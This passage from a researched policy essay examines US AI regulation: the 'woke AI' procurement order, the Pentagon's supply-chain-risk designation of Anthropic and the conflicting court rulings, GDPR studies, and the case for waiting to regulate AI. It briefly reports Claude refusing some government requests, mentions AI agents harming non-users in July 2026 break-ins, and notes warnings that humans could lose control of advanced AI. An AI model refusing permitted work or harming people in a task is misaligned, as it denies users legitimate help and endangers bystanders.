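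The federal government can also influence AI companies through what it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. The order applies only to government contracts, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers.

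A law requiring every chatbot to be neutral in this sense would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, because officials would decide which opinions count as bias. The government has much more freedom as a customer. An agency that wants a program to summarize tax rules need not buy one that lectures taxpayers. But the Supreme Court has set two limits. In 1996 it held that a county may not end a trash hauler's contract for criticizing county officials, and in 2013 it held that the government may not use funding to control what a group says outside the program it pays for. The order would conflict with the second limit if agencies demanded changes to the model that a company sells to everyone else. However, a company with only one main model might make those changes anyway to keep its federal customers, and it would be hard to prove that the government had forced it to.

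### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

According to the Northern District of California's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026 that it had three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products,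 and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed within days.

The government has a serious security argument. A commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work, and Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. The government, unlike Amodei, is also accountable to voters. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he does not accept that a vital supplier should control lawful military uses. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Both courts that heard the dispute agreed that it could, but they disagreed about the penalties that went beyond that.

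The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo that warned of hidden access to Claude. Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government largely dropped that argument. The memo also said Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, which Lin treated as evidence of illegal retaliation for speech. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official was still e-mailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

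The other case went the opposite way on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute behind that designation, passed in 2018, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas thought that Claude's built-in restrictions met that definition. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but did not agree that it had caused the exclusion. The Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic for years while the company argued for limits on AI, and acted only when it refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not reach the speech claim, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation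 Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026).

The statutes' different wording explains part of the conflict, but the judges also read the same events differently. Katsas relied on occasions when Claude had refused government requests. Lin found that the known example involved the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, while Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

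Katsas's timeline convincingly explains what triggered the designation, but not why the penalty was so severe. A customer who dislikes a contract term can stop buying, as Anthropic's lawyer pointed out at the hearing (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Lin's evidence is more useful on severity, though the measures before her were broader and included the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

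Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation was still in force in mid-November, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

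### Few rules and wide discretion

The government became involved in Anthropic's business despite light regulation. Congress had not decided whether the military may use AI to watch Americans or choose targets, so Anthropic and a cabinet secretary argued about it in contract negotiations. Gaps in data law also made permission for "all lawful uses" broader than it sounds. Federal agencies can buy personal data from brokers and could use a model to combine it into detailed profiles of millions of people, perhaps without breaking any law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

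The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks, as quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is a reasonable objection to letting a company make military policy, but Congress could make the policy instead. A statute limiting AI surveillance would bind the president and every supplier equally, so no contractor would need a veto.

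More statutes would not necessarily reduce officials' discretion. The Cato Institute fears political misuse of release permits, but an agency with large contracts to award can punish a company without any permit law. Much depends on how precisely Congress defines the power it grants. The statute in Lin's case required the Pentagon to explain in writing why milder measures would not work, and she found nothing in the record showing which ones it had considered. The 2018 statute has a similar requirement but a broader definition of risk, and the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had stayed within it.

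## What light regulation achieved and what it cost

The usual argument for regulating AI lightly relies on the claim that American internet companies succeeded because the government left them alone. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that Europe was "late to the race" in AI because its digital rules had held companies back, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). American companies clearly lead. By one count from 2020, they made up 73% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and European companies less than 4%. Scholars disagree about how much of that lead came from the law.

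### The legal explanation for Silicon Valley

The best-known version of the claim is in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014), which had research funding from Google. Chander argues that American legislators and judges changed the law to help internet companies, rather than simply staying out of the way, much as some historians think 19th-century judges eased liability rules to help factories.

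American law removed much of the risk that courts would hold internet start-ups responsible for what their users posted, and Chander argues that this helped them survive the years before they made a profit. He asks readers to imagine a venture capital firm in 2005 considering a start-up that lets people share photos and videos. The start-up has millions of users but is losing money. If courts could hold it responsible for whatever its users post, a $100 million investment might go to the lawyers suing it.

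Section 230 blocked most lawsuits against online companies over users' conduct. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a 13-year-old girl had joined the social network by claiming to be 18, and a 19-year-old man she met there assaulted her. Her family sued MySpace for not checking her age, and a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred the suit. But the protection failed about a third of the time, and companies still had to pay for the litigation.

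Copyright was the other large risk. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work copied, and in 1993 a judge held the operator of an online bulletin board liable for pictures that users had uploaded, even if he had not known about them. Two years later a White House task force called it "premature" to relax this rule. Congress relaxed it anyway in 1998, for sites that remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains. In Japan, by contrast, Google and Yahoo worried that copyright law made search engines illegal, so they put their search servers in other countries.

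The Japanese example is good evidence because it shows companies changing their behavior for a legal reason. But American copyright law also destroyed Napster and several other start-ups, so it was not always lenient. A comparison between countries also cannot separate the effects of law from those of other differences, as Chander partly acknowledges. China is hard to fit into the theory because its government makes platforms censor their users, yet Alibaba and Tencent grew there, with a huge home market and few American competitors in it.

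### Other reasons Europe fell behind

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, replies that most of Europe's strict rules came too late to explain the gap. Google began in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but the EU opened its first antitrust investigation of Google in 2010, and the GDPR took effect in 2018. Europe produced no equivalent of Google before 2010 either, when the main EU laws on the subject were a milder data-protection directive from 1995 and a directive from 2000 that, like Section 230, did not make platforms monitor their users.

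She thinks four other differences matter more:

- **Market size.** An American start-up can sell to the whole country in one language. The EU has 24 official languages and 27 national legal systems, and in 2015 only 4% of the digital services that people used there came from another member state.
- **Capital.** In the late 1970s the United States let pension funds invest in riskier assets. By some estimates, the money entrusted to venture capital funds then grew tenfold in the early 1980s. European start-ups relied more on banks, which dislike risk.
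- **Bankruptcy.** Founders often borrow in their own names before any investor appears. If the company fails, many European countries make them wait longer than the United States does to be free of the debt.
- **Immigration.** A 2018 study found that 55% of American billion-dollar companies had an immigrant founder. The brothers who started the payments company Stripe grew up in Ireland, went to college in the United States and founded the company in San Francisco.

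The argument about timing is convincing against anyone who blames the GDPR for Europe's lack of a Google, but less convincing against Chander. Unlike Section 230, the 2000 directive protected a platform only if it removed illegal material it knew about. Bradford's list of early European rules also leaves out copyright, where Chander's evidence is strongest. Privacy rules older than the GDPR had some effect too. Economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found that online advertising, which is how Google and Facebook made their money, became significantly less effective in Europe after an earlier privacy directive.

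Bradford admits that it is hard to measure how much each of her four factors contributed. However, her account, unlike Chander's, explains why the American lead in computing is older than the laws that supposedly caused it. Apple, Intel and Microsoft were already large companies before Section 230. Lenient liability rules were probably essential to sites such as YouTube, which publish whatever people upload, but they explain much less of the American lead in technology as a whole.

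### What the GDPR did to investment and apps

The GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018, and having a specific start date lets economists study its impact more directly than they can study the origins of Silicon Valley. Because investment in Europe might have fallen even without the law, the better studies use difference-in-differences. They measure how much Europe changed after the law took effect, subtract how much a similar place without the law changed over the same period, and attribute the remainder to the law. This is valid only if both places would have changed by the same amount without the law.

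*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European and American start-ups in this way, with only about four months of data from after the law took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and put the fall in monthly deals at 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Deals fell by about 31% for ventures that depended heavily on data and by 34% for those at an early stage. That pattern makes it more likely that the law was responsible, because there is no particular reason a general slump in Europe would hit data companies harder.

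Comparing Europe with the United States overstates Europe's loss if the law caused deals to move from one to the other. Suppose each has 100 deals a month, and ten of Europe's move to America. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but it now has 90 to America's 110, so the comparison shows a fall of about 18%. Jia, Jin and Wagman raised this possibility in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. They later got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States, so movement to America probably does not account for the whole effect. The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce the law.

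In a newer paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that American investors made significantly fewer deals in the EU after May 2018, especially with new and data-related ventures. They turned to companies closer to home. When they did invest in Europe, they more often joined a group led by a European investor, which made up for part of the decline. A privacy law can apparently make a shortage of capital worse, which is a problem for Bradford's argument because it treats that shortage and strict regulation as separate causes.

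*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Using an economic model of the app market, it estimated that the law reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

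Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google caused much of this. Google was then removing old and low-quality apps for the first time in its store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day in late March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the months after the law, roughly what it had lost in the period before. Downloads from the app stores rose by about 16% between late 2017 and late 2018.

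This criticism seriously weakens the claim that a third of apps left because of the GDPR. Apple's store is an imperfect comparison because the GDPR applied there too, but if the law had made a third of all apps unprofitable, many should have vanished from both stores. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss. Kollnig and Binns suggest that stricter review by Google kept out copies of existing apps, which is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence of how many copies it blocked. They accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable.

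None of these studies measures how much privacy people gained, though NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that European apps became less intrusive, which was the purpose of the law. Counts of deals and apps are also crude measures of innovation, because a start-up that never gets funded may have been a bad idea. Still, the investment studies are careful enough to support the conclusion that the GDPR did real economic harm and that young companies bore a disproportionate share of it. Bradford concedes this about small companies but argues that privacy rules can also lead companies to invent better products. She cites Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Most refused, and Apple's own advertising business grew. But Apple did this by choice, so the example shows that privacy can be profitable, not that a law would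 make it so.

### What people paid for light regulation

Chander wrote that there is "a price to be paid" for American innovation, and the girl in the MySpace case is one of the people who were harmed. It is harder to say how much harm stricter laws would have prevented.

**Data breaches.** In 2017 hackers stole the personal details of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit bureau that had left a known software flaw unrepaired. Federal rules on credit reporting and data security already covered the company, though people often blame the breach on weak American privacy law. Breaches are common in Europe too. British Airways lost the details of more than 400,000 customers in the summer of 2018, just after the GDPR took effect. Better evidence comes from American states, which adopted breach laws at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky,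 Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that a narrow kind of regulation, requiring companies to tell people about a breach, reduced identity theft from breaches by only about 6%.

**Data brokers.** In 2014 the FTC reported that one broker held information on 1.4 billion consumer transactions. In 2021 the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million because employees had sold consumer lists to people running frauds aimed at the elderly, but fraud law already covered that case. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian and colleagues (2023) tested for a wider effect using Apple's change to tracking. After the change, complaints about financial fraud fell more in places with more iPhone users, by about 3% for every 10% more users. This is the most persuasive evidence on data because it suggests that collecting less information leads to less crime. A law that limited tracking might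 well have a similar effect.

**Harm to children.** There is much more research on this question, and its findings are more divided. The spread of Facebook across American colleges seems to have worsened students' mental health, as one of the judges in the Ohio case noted. In a 2018 experiment, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of adult users to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the group became slightly happier. But in 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

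An average can hide severe harm to a few people. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide, and a coroner found in 2022 that it had contributed to her death. The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles also concerned one young woman, not teenagers in general. Russell's case makes it difficult to blame American law alone, because British teenagers used the same apps even though Britain had a general data-protection law. The EU's stricter rules for platforms are too recent to show whether they make children safer.

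### Whether to wait with AI

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, believes the internet's history supports waiting to regulate. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks officials can deal with most problems as they appear, often with existing law. He recommends the same approach to AI and treats the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework as a model. In his favor, the losses from caution are hard to see, because people don't protest about inventions that never reached them.

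The Trump administration took a similar view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and tells agencies to look for rules that hinder it and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money. But the plan also recommends acting before harm occurs in some cases. It calls for the government to test advanced models for national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, evidently to help prevent an engineered epidemic.

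Critics think waiting to regulate has already failed once. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a hearing on AI in May 2023. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on it and changing it is expensive. American privacy law followed this course. The FTC asked Congress for a general statute in 2000, when the online advertising industry was small, and Congress has since had to deal with companies whose business depends on personal data.

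How badly waiting failed depends partly on the disputed evidence about teenagers, but the argument from irreversible harm does not depend on that evidence. If a hiring program wrongly rejects someone, a court can compensate them and the company can fix the program, but nobody can undo an epidemic or withdraw a dangerous model whose weights are public. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers warned in *Science* in 2024 that people might also permanently lose control of advanced AI systems. These dangers are uncertain, but waiting for proof makes little sense if only a catastrophe could provide it. This is a much stronger argument for rules against a few extreme risks than for detailed rules on every use of AI.

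Europe has meanwhile delayed part of its own AI Act. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Supporters of light regulation can reasonably say that even Europe now worries about the cost, but the delay is not evidence that these duties damaged innovation, because they had never applied. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude pictures, so the EU was not simply deregulating.

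### How AI differs from the early internet

The comparison with the internet is weakest on liability. Chander argues that investors needed to know a start-up would not be liable for what its users posted. AI companies probably lack Section 230's protection, and copyright owners have sued many of them over training data, yet investors have put enormous sums into AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, and it kept growing. Continued investment despite these risks fits Bradford's emphasis on capital better than Chander's on legal protection. But neither a small start-up in 2005 nor a small AI company today could survive such a bill.

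The GDPR hurt young companies most, but the AI laws in California and New York place their heaviest duties on the largest developers. The European evidence is therefore of little use in estimating what those laws will cost. It is more relevant to laws like Colorado's, which also cover ordinary businesses.

Governments also had time to watch how the early internet developed. A harmful website mostly affected the people who visited it, and the damage usually built up over years. An AI agent can harm people who have never used it, as the break-ins of July 2026 showed, and developers can run a powerful model internally for months before the public sees it. AI's rapid development also makes it harder to write good rules in advance, since a test designed for this year's models may be useless for next year's. That difficulty supports Thierer's side, but it does not make waiting for the first disaster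 any safer.
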